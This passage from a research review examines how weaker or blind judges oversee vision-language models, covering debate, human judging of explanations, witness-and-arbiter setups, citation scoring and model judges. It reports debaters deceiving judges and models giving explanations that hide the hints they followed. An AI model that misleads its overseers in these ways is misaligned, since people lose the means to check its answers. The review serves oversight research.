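Adhikari and Lapata compare debate only with the debaters' own accuracy and with consultancy, whereas Kenton and colleagues had tested every judge alone. Other comparisons would show how much the debate itself contributes. The judge could answer from the question and options alone, which would measure its accuracy without any account of the image. It could then answer after reading the two descriptions but no arguments. A sighted judge of similar ability would show how much accuracy the judge loses by not seeing the image, and a vote among the four models would show whether the judge improves on simply combining their answers.

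Work on image description suggests that this judge could do well on MMMU without any debate. In *OmniCaptioner*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe images. Using its descriptions, the same 32-billion-parameter model that served as the judge answered 59.2% of MMMU questions correctly. *MetaCaptioner* (2025) reports 66.8% for the same model with descriptions from an 8-billion-parameter model. The four debaters scored at most 46.8%, even though they could see the images.

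These scores are not strictly comparable, since Adhikari and Lapata used only the multiple-choice questions. Their debaters also had no special training in describing images, and such training makes a large difference. Lu and colleagues found that a smaller, 7-billion-parameter reader scored 47.5% on MMMU with descriptions from their own model, but only 22.4% with descriptions from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, one of the four debaters. With descriptions that poor, the arguments could well have contained information the judge needed.

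A text-only model can also learn about an image by questioning a model that can see it. In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a text-only model questions a small vision-language model for up to five turns. The small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 54.0% on MMMU by itself before it was trained further for this role. With the trained model answering questions, GPT-4 scored 64.6% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.4%, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.8% with no information about the image. Most of the gain did not depend on a long exchange, since GPT-4 still scored 64.0% when limited to a single turn.

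This arrangement resembles consultancy with a cooperative consultant. The small model has no answer to defend, so the result provides little evidence about whether a blind judge can detect a false description. It does show that a strong text-only reader can raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about ten points without an opponent. Adhikari and Lapata's design cannot separate this kind of effect from the effect of debate.

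One published verdict concerns whether a picture contains fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. The first debater counts two grey cars and one minivan but answers yes, which contradicts its own count. The second debater says one of the two "cars" is a tandem bicycle, which leaves one car and one minivan, and answers no. The answer is no on either count, so the judge only had to compare two numbers and did not have to decide which debater had seen the picture correctly.

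The judge does answer no, but for other reasons. It repeats the first debater's claim that two is less than one without pointing out the mistake. It prefers the second debater because that debater's description of the image includes the bicycle, while the first debater's mentions only clouds and sky. The judge also concludes that the second debater's premises scored highly on every criterion, just after giving them 2 out of 3 for acceptability. At least in this case, the scoring procedure did not really determine the verdict.

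### Training sighted models on blind verdicts

Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts as training data. The 32-billion-parameter model rewrote each verdict as an explanation, usually 100 to 120 tokens long. They instructed it to write as if it could see the image and to leave out the debaters and the judge. In the boat example, the answer is yes, and the explanation is that the black umbrella is at the front of the boat, with the blue one directly below it and partly hidden. They then trained a vision-language model to produce these explanations from the image and the question.

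The method needs no answer key, since the judge supplies every answer. For each benchmark, Adhikari and Lapata tested models they had trained only on explanations from the other two. Two of these models, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, had also been debaters. The published version adds results for Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL to those in the preprint. The table gives accuracy over all three benchmarks combined.

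| Model | Before training (%) | Trained on consultancy verdicts (%) | Trained on debate verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

Training on debate verdicts gave the best overall result for all four models, with half as much data as consultancy, since each disagreement produces two consultancies but only one debate. The advantage over consultancy was clearest for LLaVA-1.5, the weakest model, which got worse when trained on consultancy verdicts.

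The overall figures depend heavily on MME, which supplies 63% of the questions. On MathVista, training on debate verdicts lowered Qwen2-VL's score from 56.7% to 53.0% and raised Qwen2.5-VL's from 70.3% to 71.5%. Training on consultancy verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-VL's MathVista score to 58.5%. On MME, consultancy verdicts were slightly better than debate verdicts for both Qwen models.

The training's success is surprising because the judge was wrong on about four in ten of the disputed questions. The students might have ignored the judge's less systematic mistakes, as the image classifiers did in the weak-to-strong experiments. Or they may mainly have learned to reason before answering, by imitating a larger model that does so. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on MME rose from 74.6% to 85.4%, although it had trained only on college-level and mathematical questions from the other benchmarks. For this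 model and Qwen2-VL, consultancy verdicts produced roughly nine tenths of the overall gain, so most of the benefit did not require an opponent.

A useful control would have been to train the same models on explanations that the 32-billion-parameter model wrote without hearing any debate. This training might also have improved the models. Huang and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step, and it scored 54.0% on MMMU, compared with 51.9% after training on debate verdicts. The two studies did not use exactly the same questions, but the comparison suggests that a better prompt could have produced part of the gain.

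The results also depend on the training method. In the preprint, Adhikari and Lapata trained the models for the MMMU test only on MathVista verdicts, because models also trained on MME tended to answer yes or no and ignore the multiple-choice format. The published version uses both, with different training settings. After training on debate verdicts, LLaVA-OneVision scored 51.1% on MMMU in the preprint and 49.4% in the published version. Its MME score rose from 82.1% to 85.4%. Both differences are larger than debate's one-point advantage over consultancy for the same model.

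### Earlier image debates and the stated limits

Adhikari and Lapata believe they are the first to investigate debate in multimodal settings and its potential for letting blind models supervise sighted ones. The first part of this claim is too broad, because Irving and colleagues ran debates over the pixels of handwritten digits in 2018, and Kenton and colleagues ran written debates about MMMU images in 2024, with a judge that saw the images. The new elements in 2025 were a text-only judge of written arguments about images, two debaters who both defend their own answers, and the use of the verdicts for training. Later in 2025, *WISE* also had text-only and sighted models debate questions about images, but to reach a consensus rather than to test a supervisor.

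The limits that Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge mainly concern the debaters. A debater has to follow the rules, describe the image in detail and argue coherently, which not every small model can do. Even a model that does all this can be plainly wrong and still deceive the judge. They also note that every new kind of task needs its own guidelines. Their guidelines for describing and comparing objects in a picture would not suit a model that takes actions in a complex environment.

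The computation required also limits debate. One debate requires two descriptions, four speeches and a verdict that averages more than 700 tokens, and each additional round lengthens the text that every model has to read. Adhikari and Lapata stopped at two rounds because the debaters could not process much more text. Summarising the earlier rounds would shorten the text, but it requires another model call and may omit the detail that would settle the dispute.

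They also caution against using such verdicts in place of people for decisions that need human judgment, such as identifying hate speech or fake news. For future work, they suggest letting the judge see part of the image, or finding better ways to tie the debaters' arguments to visual evidence. The first option would require a different judge, since the one in these experiments cannot process images.

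## People as judges of a model's explanations, 2025–2026

The judge in Adhikari and Lapata's debates was a language model. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar task to people. Without seeing the image, participants read a question about it, a vision-language model's answer and the model's explanation, then judged whether the answer was right. People who are blind or have low vision face this task whenever they ask a model about a photograph, but the participants were ordinary crowd workers with university degrees.

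### Judging an answer from its explanation

The main study used 100 questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs that also require general knowledge, and 100 from VizWiz, the collection of blind people's questions about their own photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered half of each set wrongly. Each participant judged five right answers and five wrong ones, without knowing the split, and could choose "unsure". A correct verdict earned ten cents and a mistaken one cost ten cents. For each dataset, thirty people gave a total of 300 verdicts in each version of the experiment.

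When participants had only the explanation to go on, 59.1% of their definite verdicts on A-OKVQA were correct, where guessing would give 50%. Most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. They accepted 60.7% of the wrong answers and rejected 14.0% of the right ones. On VizWiz, the figures were 55.3% and 20.0%.

In a follow-up experiment, participants first judged each answer without its explanation and then judged it again after reading the explanation. Across the seven groups that did this for A-OKVQA, the share of "unsure" verdicts fell from 71% to 24%, but the accuracy of the definite verdicts rose only from about 59% to 61%. This comparison may understate how much the explanations helped, since the answers people were willing to judge without one were presumably the easiest.

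An explanation can also report an observation that the model did not make. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tests models with misleading hints, placed either in the text or on the image. In one example, the model reports the colour red and picks the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. When both kinds of hint together led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to wrong answers about pictures of polygons, 41 of its 49 explanations did not mention the marks on the image. Someone who reads such an explanation without seeing the image cannot tell it from an honest report.

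### Scores for an explanation's quality

He and colleagues tried to help participants by showing them scores for two qualities of the explanation. The first, visual fidelity, is the share of its visual details that another model can confirm. GPT-4o turns the details into yes/no questions and answers them from the image, much like the labeller in *RLAIF-V*:

visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

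The second, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation separates the chosen answer from the alternatives. GPT-4o hides any mention of the options in the explanation and rewrites each option as a statement. Another model then estimates the probability P that the explanation implies each statement:

contrastiveness = P(chosen answer) / sum of P over all options

For example, one question is what time of day a photograph shows. The model answers "noon" and cites a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The right answer is "afternoon". GPT-4o confirms half of the details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation mentions the clock but not the time on it, so it supports "afternoon" (P = 0.72) almost as well as "noon" (P = 0.98). The other two options get almost no support, so contrastiveness is about 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. The product of the two scores is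 about 0.29, which should make a reader suspicious.

Showing participants this product raised their accuracy on A-OKVQA by 11.1 points, to 70.2%. They accepted 45.3% of the wrong answers, 15.4 points fewer than with the explanation alone. Another group saw random numbers presented as the same kind of score. Readers can calculate from the published percentages how many verdicts of each kind the groups gave, out of 150 on right answers and 150 on wrong ones. Verdicts that neither accepted nor rejected an answer were "unsure".

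| Shown with the explanation | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 118 | 21 | 91 | 44 |
| Random score | 104 | 27 | 76 | 50 |
| Product of the two scores | 122 | 13 | 68 | 69 |

Someone who is persuaded by any explanation would accept right and wrong answers equally often, so the difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well people tell them apart. The difference was 18 percentage points without a score, 19 with random scores and 36 with the real score. Random scores still cut the acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, about two thirds of the reduction from the real score, because they made people more suspicious of all answers. Reporting only the acceptance of wrong answers would therefore have made random scores look useful.

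The table groups verdicts by whether the model's answer was right. Because a right answer can come with a false explanation, the table cannot show how often people believed true explanations.

Participants were sometimes more accurate with a written description than with a number. When they read which visual details GPT-4o had confirmed and which it had not, their accuracy on A-OKVQA was 68.6%, compared with 62.9% when they saw the visual fidelity number alone. On VizWiz, accuracy was 69.1% with the details and 64.7% with the number. However, participants were less accurate on A-OKVQA when they read a list of the other options that the explanation supported (61.3%) than when they saw the contrastiveness number (64.1%).

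This is good evidence that people can make use of help, but much of the help came from GPT-4o, a stronger model that could see the image. On a larger A-OKVQA sample, GPT-4o answered 91.0% of questions correctly and LLaVA answered 69.6%. The developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to check it with. He et al. found that two smaller models could also produce informative visual fidelity scores, but did not show those scores to participants.

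The answer key was also a problem for the best model, GPT-4o. On VizWiz, the answers marked wrong had slightly higher combined scores than those marked right. An expert reviewed 20 of the answers marked wrong that had high visual fidelity and found that 12 were valid. One was "downtown Toronto", for which the key had only descriptions such as "tall buildings".

### When believing everything works better

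Half of the answers in these experiments were wrong, which makes suspicion more useful than it would be with most current models. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions. Compared with believing every answer, a person's rejections reduce mistakes only if

(1 − a) × share of wrong answers rejected > a × share of right answers rejected

Without a score, participants rejected 44 of 150 wrong answers and 21 of 150 right ones. At those rates, their rejections improve on accepting every answer only if the model is right less than 68% of the time. With the combined score, that limit rises to 84%. On the larger sample, LLaVA's accuracy was above 68% and GPT-4o's was well above 84%. People might reject fewer right answers from a better model, but if they didn't, they would be right more often by accepting all of GPT-4o's answers.

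A judge who believed every answer would catch none of the model's mistakes. A suspicious judge may still be useful if missing one battery is worse than raising many false alarms.

### Judges who can see the image

Earlier experiments showed people the image and asked them to predict whether a model would answer correctly. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports results from 280 crowd workers. Workers without practice were right 62.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for always predicting success. Workers who first made 50 predictions and learned after each one whether the model had succeeded did 13 points better. Explanations made no significant difference, whether they were heat maps of the regions the model relied on or charts of its confidence in its top five answers. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the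 task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) collected over 10,000 predictions from 90 participants and found that explanations made people better at predicting whether the system would answer correctly. The improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. Some of the explanations used labels and descriptions that people had written for the images, so they may have exposed the system's mistakes by adding information the system lacked.

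Other early studies measured trust, which is easy to raise without helping people judge a model. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), crowd workers compared two image-captioning models and more often trusted the one trained to rely on the same image regions as people. But they saw only cases where both captions were correct, so the study did not test whether they would have trusted a wrong caption. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages with a model's help, and faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust in its predictions.

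Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether models' explanations would reveal an obvious defect, the lack of colour information. They gave several models greyscale images and kept the questions that the models had answered correctly with colour images but got wrong with greyscale ones. The 160 participants saw the colour images and did not know that the models had received greyscale versions. One model, when asked about the season in a photograph, answered "fall", because "the trees are green and the grass is dry".

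Half of the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw explanations. On a five-point scale, average ratings of the models' competence on the greyscale questions ranged from 1.60 to 1.91 without explanations and from 1.88 to 2.21 with them. Even ratings of the models' ability to recognise colours rose. Explanations therefore led participants to give the models undeserved credit, but the ratings stayed low. These participants could see the image and still recognised that something was wrong, whereas people in He and colleagues' experiment, who could not see the image, believed most of the wrong answers.

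Explanations can be more useful if they lead people to evidence they can check. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a test in which 17 people judged a model's answers using explanations that mark the relevant part of a document. Participants recognized 88% of the right answers as right and 91% of the wrong answers as wrong. When they had only the visual explanation, they worked out the right answer 88% of the time if the model had been right and 15% of the time if it had been wrong. The test was small, and checking a marked line of text takes no expertise beyond reading.

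### When the image needs an expert

Scientific figures and medical scans are harder to check. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 469,000 claims about figures from scientific papers. Some match the figure, and a model altered others to make them false. In one example, the judge sees two CT scans taken eight months apart and must decide whether they support the claim that a patient's disease was stable.

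Two experts independently judged each of 200 claims using the figure and its caption. Those who judged medical claims had graduate degrees in medicine, nursing or health sciences, and the others had graduate degrees in science or engineering. The pairs agreed on 79.6% of general science claims and 65.4% of medical ones.

These figures measure agreement, so the experts' accuracy could be higher or lower. When two experts disagree, at most one of them is right. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed (1 + agreement) / 2, which is about 90% for general science and 83% for medicine. It could be much lower if the experts often make the same mistake.

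Ansari and colleagues also showed experts 1,295 claims together with the supposedly correct verdicts. The experts agreed with these verdicts on 79.2% of general science claims and 84.9% of medical ones. Ansari and colleagues attribute the higher medical figure to the easier task, but experts who were unsure about a scan may have gone along with the verdict they were shown. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it used different claims and measured one expert's agreement with a verdict rather than agreement between two experts.

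If experts defer in this way, a model's answer could affect them similarly. The title of Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, indicates that help and harm can occur together. Higher average accuracy may therefore hide mistakes that physicians would not have made alone.

### A sandwiching test for image questions

A sandwiching experiment would bring both groups together by scoring non-experts helped by a model against experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* divides the experiment into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then assess the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the experiment until they can say whether methods of that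 type work, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to software requirements and measures success by how closely non-experts' supervision of the model approaches that of experts.

A general search found no sandwiching experiments on image questions, although one may exist under another name. In the study by He and colleagues, participants judged answers without seeing the image, and there were no experts to compare them with. The study by Ansari and colleagues included only experts.

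Such a test would first need images that non-experts misread and experts read correctly. Most photographs in VQA v2 would be too easy, but X-rays of suitcases could work, with airport screeners as the experts and passengers as the non-experts. The experimenter would pack the suitcases to be sure of the right answers, because M2-Verify suggests that experts' opinions alone can be unreliable. The model would have to find batteries better than the passengers do but still make mistakes, including some that the screeners would catch.

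The passengers would judge some suitcases without help, some after seeing the model's answer, some with an explanation as well, and some with the oversight method under test. Hiding the X-ray from some passengers would also separate the access gap from the ability gap. The share of wrong answers from the model should match its usual error rate, and the experimenter should count accepted wrong answers separately from rejected right ones.

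Comparing against the passengers' accuracy alone would set too low a standard. The passengers would also have to be more accurate than the model and than people who only question it about the answer it believes, as in open consultancy. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies in which human judges with extra assistance did no better overall than judges in open consultancy. Its researchers knew of no public test in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

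## Debate that marks evidence on the image, 2025–2026

In the small document test described earlier, people judged answers well when the explanation marked the line of text they needed to read. A debater could do the same for a photograph by drawing a box around the object in dispute. A box is of little use to a judge that cannot see the image, such as the one in the debates run by Adhikari and Lapata.

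Some debate systems give the judge the image. In *iMAD* (2025), one debater supports an answer and another opposes it, and both are instructed to "justify from the image". They describe objects, attributes and positions in words, and the judge checks each round against the picture. In *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026), several vision-language models revise their answers after reading each other's. A judge is then prompted to read the image itself, use the debate only as auxiliary evidence, and choose one of the answers given in the debate. If every debater says that a suitcase holds four batteries, the judge has to answer four even if it sees five.

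### What a marked region can settle

In the earlier debate about grey cars and minivans, one debater said that one of the two "cars" was a tandem bicycle. A box around that object would let almost any sighted judge see whether this was true, and then count the cars without relying on either debater.

In a crowded suitcase, a box around the cylinder behind the belt buckle would help show that both debaters mean the same object, but not whether it is a battery or a lipstick. Marking a region therefore narrows the ability gap in finding objects but not in recognising them.

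When the question is how many batteries an image shows, a debater arguing for four can box four batteries but cannot mark the absence of a fifth. The opponent's failure to box a fifth is good evidence only if the opponent would have found one that was there. Accurate marks can also mislead. If the image shows five batteries, a judge who checks the four boxed ones may stop looking unless the opponent boxes the fifth.

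### When text overrides the image

A judge that is given the image may not rely on it, and a debate adds a lot of text alongside the image. *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (2024) had already tested how misleading text affects question-answering models, using 1,000 cases that paired images with deceptive prompts. It found that a simple remedy could double the models' accuracy.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied what they call contextual sycophancy, in which text supplied with an image overrides what the image shows. Half of their 998 cases use ordinary photographs, and the other half use AI-generated pictures of scenes that conflict with common sense. For example, if a picture showed a snowman on a sunny beach and the question was what the snowman is standing on, the false text might say that it stands in a snowy garden, which is what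 people would expect without looking.

They kept the image and question fixed and changed only the text, so a change in the answer shows the effect of the text. They also tried a procedure with two steps:

1. A witness, which is the model under test, sees the image and the question but not the text, and reports what it sees.
2. An arbiter reads the question, the text and the witness's report, and answers. The arbiter does not receive the image.

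The arbiter is told to favour the witness when the witness is confident and contradicts the text. It can rely on the text or on general knowledge when the witness has low confidence or reports that the relevant detail is not visible. In one variant, the witness also reads the text. The table gives accuracy on the strange pictures, with false text in every column except the first.

| Model | Image only (%) | Image and text together (%) | Arbiter, witness reads the text (%) | Arbiter, witness does not read the text (%) |
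|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1 repeated the false claim in 92.0% of cases when it received the image and text together, despite instructions in the prompt to prioritize the image. Most of its recovery came from splitting the task between a witness and an arbiter and telling the arbiter how to weigh the witness's report, since accuracy reached 63.7% even when the witness had read the text. Hiding the text from the witness added another 20.5 points. This made much less difference for the other models, and it lowered accuracy for Kimi-K2.5.

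When GPT-5.1's witness report was scored directly as an answer, it was right 49.7% of the time, 34.5 percentage points less often than the arbiter's answer. Some of that difference may come from the arbiter turning a long description into a direct answer rather than from weighing the evidence.

### Misreading and misreporting

A model can answer a question about an image incorrectly because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but reported something else. A developer would want to know which, because better visual perception would fix only the first problem. GPT-5.1 often supplied the relevant detail when it described the same picture without the text, so poor perception cannot account for most of its mistakes when the text was present.

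It is still unclear whether the text changed what the model picked up from the image, or whether the model recognized that the snowman was on a beach but still followed the text in placing it in a garden. Answers alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and neither requires an intention to mislead. Lai and Huang hypothesize that later training leads some models to treat an accompanying sentence almost as an instruction, while others use it as a clue to what the question is about.

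The table shows the second kind of use. Five of the six models were more accurate with the false text than with the image alone, although the prompts for the two conditions also differed in wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. Even a false sentence about a snowy garden indicates that the question is about the ground under the snowman. Milder versions of the false text also raised GPT-5.1's accuracy, to 39.1% and 48.3%, but the most detailed version lowered it to 7.9%.

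True text also lowered accuracy, from 26.3% to 17.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 56.3% to 44.1% for Gemini 2.5. These drops are hard to explain if the text was accurate, and nobody had separately checked it by hand.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which model writes the text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences in the main experiment. When GPT-4o wrote them for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with image and text together. The two-step procedure still raised GPT-5.1's score to 85.0%, but the other three models tested this way did better with image and text together. The 7.9% figure is therefore best read as showing that text can outweigh the image, not as an estimate of how often it does. Lai and Huang describe their benchmark as a stress test for the same reason.

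### Letting the judge look first

A false speech in a debate is much like the false sentence in these experiments, except that an opponent can contradict it. A sighted judge could therefore take the simple precaution of writing down what the image shows before reading any argument. *Seeing Before Agreeing* instructs the judge to read the image itself, but includes the debate in the same prompt. For GPT-5.1, a stronger instruction to trust the image raised accuracy on the false-text cases from 7.9% to 50.5%, compared with 84.2% when the separate witness looked at the image first. Kimi-K2.5 did better with the stronger instruction (68.3%) than with the witness (58.8%), so a developer would have to test the precaution on the particular judge.

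A judge who describes the image before the debate may also stick to that description when a debater correctly points out the battery behind the buckle. Such corrections are the main reason to hold a debate. A study of this method would have to measure how many true corrections the judge rejects, as well as how many false claims.

The arbiter is a blind judge. It never sees the image, yet it answers up to 86.4% of the questions correctly. Its task is much easier than that of the judge in Adhikari and Lapata's debates, however, because the witness has no answer to defend and the arbiter has instructions on which source to prefer. In a debate, both descriptions of the image come from parties trying to win, and the judge has no such rule.

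### Claims that cite their source

A judge can check an answer more easily if each claim cites its evidence. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can provide such citations for video and audio. Every sentence that reports something observable must cite the type of source and the time, such as the audio from 0:42 to 0:46. Sentences that only draw a conclusion need no citation.

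The evaluation splits each cited sentence into single facts and checks them against the cited segments. It uses four quantities:

coverage = observable sentences with a citation / all observable sentences

recall = facts that the cited segments fully support / all facts checked

precision = relevant citations / all citations, counted fact by fact

score = coverage × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

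If a model writes ten observable sentences and gives citations for eight, its coverage is 0.8. If recall is 0.75 and precision is 0.5, attribution, the last part of the formula, is 0.6, and the score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Multiplying by coverage stops a model from getting a high score by citing only its safest claim.

Human annotators applied this procedure to 80 responses, ten from each of four models on each of two datasets. The table gives the results for two of the models as percentages.

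| Model and dataset | Answer accuracy | Coverage | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, WorldSense | 58.0 | 85.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, WorldSense | 60.0 | 76.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Video-MMMU | 72.0 | 57.1 | 32.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, Video-MMMU | 86.0 | 59.7 | 24.8 |

On Video-MMMU, Gemini-3-Pro gave the most accurate answers but supported them poorly. The contrast is large, though each attribution figure is based on only ten responses. A judge who rejected every answer with a faulty citation would therefore reject many correct answers, and training on those verdicts would penalize the model for giving them.

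Improving citations can also make answers less accurate. When Wan and colleagues separated the reasoning from the writing of citations, the citation score rose by 9.6 points on average, but accuracy on complex tasks often fell. More computation for reasoning improved the citations of larger models such as Gemini-3-Pro but worsened those of smaller models.

Citing a four-second segment of a long recording, like drawing a box on a crowded photograph, saves the judge from searching. The judge still has to understand what the segment shows.

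### Debate among peers

Many systems called debates have a different purpose from oversight. Their developers want several models to reach a better answer together than any of them would alone. *WISE* is an example for image questions, and reports gains of 2–7% over earlier methods of this kind. It divides the work among three roles:

1. Solvers, which can see the image, each propose an answer with their reasoning.
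2. Reflectors rate each answer as wrong (0), uncertain (1) or right (2), and explain the rating. Some reflectors can be text-only models.
3. An orchestrator summarises the criticism, writes questions that challenge each solver, and starts another round unless the models have reached a consensus.

A statistical method for combining the judgments of unreliable observers, first published in 1979, then selects the final answer. It estimates how often each model errs from how the models agree with one another, without an answer key, and gives less weight to models that seem to answer at random. In one puzzle about the heights of four ladders, no solver gave the correct answer in the first round. The correct answer appeared in later rounds, and the statistical method selected it even though the debate had ranked a wrong answer highest.

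On SMART-840, a set of problems from children's mathematics competitions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemma3 together scored 68.1%. An earlier debate system with the same three models scored 62.0%. GPT-4.1 alone, using the most common of its repeated answers, scored 63.2%, so the gain over this stronger baseline was about five points.

The gains seem to depend on having different models. The table shows results on 825 computer-generated variants of these puzzles.

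| Models | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 as solver and reflector | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 as solver and reflector | 17.5 |
| Both models as solvers and reflectors | 26.9 |

A model that criticises its own answers adds no new visual evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that earlier successes with debate do not imply that it will help when identical models are limited by the same evidence.

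*WISE* also reports that models without vision make useful reflectors. GPT-4o scored 47.7% on SMART-840 when it reviewed its own answers and 51.5% when two text-only models reviewed them. Most of the improvement came from problems with text alone, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.6%. On problems with an image, it rose only from 38.4% to 39.7%. The text-only reviewers were good at catching faulty reasoning but helped little when the answer depended on the picture, as one would expect from an access gap.

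### Why agreement is a different test

Comparing a peer debate's final answer with an answer key measures the group's accuracy, but not whether a weaker member could tell when a stronger one was wrong, because the stronger member's own answer counts towards the result and may simply prevail.

Suppose three models examine the suitcase. Two count four batteries, and the strongest finds the fifth. If the others persuade it to change its answer, all three agree on the wrong count. The statistical method offers limited protection because it treats models that usually agree with the majority as more reliable, so it has trouble distinguishing a model that regularly finds what its peers miss from one that regularly makes mistakes.

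If all three models answer five because the strongest persuaded the others, they are right, but it might also have persuaded them to answer six. To test supervision, the experimenter would keep a weaker model as the judge and compare how often it accepts a stronger model's correct and incorrect answers.

---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I left out* Debate with Images *and MM-DeceptionBench (pages S7–S9), so the parts of the brief about them are missing. The researcher reports that the arXiv copy was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address, and asks you to confirm whether the refusal covers the work itself. I found no confirmation. If you clear those pages, the section should be rewritten with that study at its centre.*

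## Vision-language models as judges, and whether they use the image, 2024–2026

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to judge other models' answers about images. These judges rank models on benchmarks, pick the best of several answers and supply rewards for training. They normally receive the image, which closes the access gap, but they may perceive it poorly or reach verdicts that don't depend on it.

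### How a model judge works

The developer writes a prompt containing the question, the image, one or two answers and instructions for judging. In single-answer scoring, the judge marks one answer, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In reference-guided scoring, it marks an answer against a supplied correct answer. The developer may also list criteria, such as accuracy and level of detail, for the judge to mark separately. Models often favour the first answer in a pair, so careful experimenters run every comparison in both orders.

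Vision-language models are attractive as judges mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human annotators. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that a person took about 65 seconds to check a pair of answers. At that rate, checking all 3,785 candidate pairs once would take about 68 hours. For the later *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) paid annotators $85 an hour and had three of them rate each pair.

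Developers may also expect a model that answers questions well to judge answers well. This is a weak guide to choosing a judge. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, point out that Claude Opus 4.6 often ranks highly on general leaderboards but missed more errors than its rivals when comparing answers. (This is a different group from the Khan and colleagues who ran the story debates in 2024.)

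### The first benchmarks of judges

VL-RewardBench contains 1,250 pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. Li and colleagues wanted pairs that are hard for models to judge. They started from existing preference datasets, including RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, and had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong.

People then checked these pairs and discarded about three quarters of them, leaving 932. Some of the discarded pairs had a wrong label or two wrong answers. Others had two right answers that differed only in style, a poor image, or a question that needed specialist knowledge. Guo found something similar in ImageNet, where a label was often bad if every model disagreed with it. Li and colleagues also added 318 pairs of answers to college-level and mathematical questions. These pairs had not gone through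 the small models.

GPT-4o judged 65.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception, because error rates were above 67% on pairs about which objects an image contains or what they are, but 41.8% on reasoning pairs. However, most of the perception pairs had been filtered for difficulty and the reasoning pairs had not, so the comparison provides little evidence about which skill is weaker in general.

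*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 pairs in six areas, including VQA, knowledge and safety. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy. Researchers soon used both benchmarks to test trained reward models as well as prompted judges, as in *BaseReward* (2025).

### Multimodal RewardBench 2 and its human figure

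Multimodal RewardBench 2 has four tasks with 1,000 pairs each, but only one involves answering questions about images. The others are generating images, editing them, and producing text mixed with images. The question-answering task draws on six existing benchmarks, mostly about spatial relations, fine visual detail and comparisons between several images.

| Judge | Average of four tasks (%) | Questions about images (%) |
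|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 51.9 |

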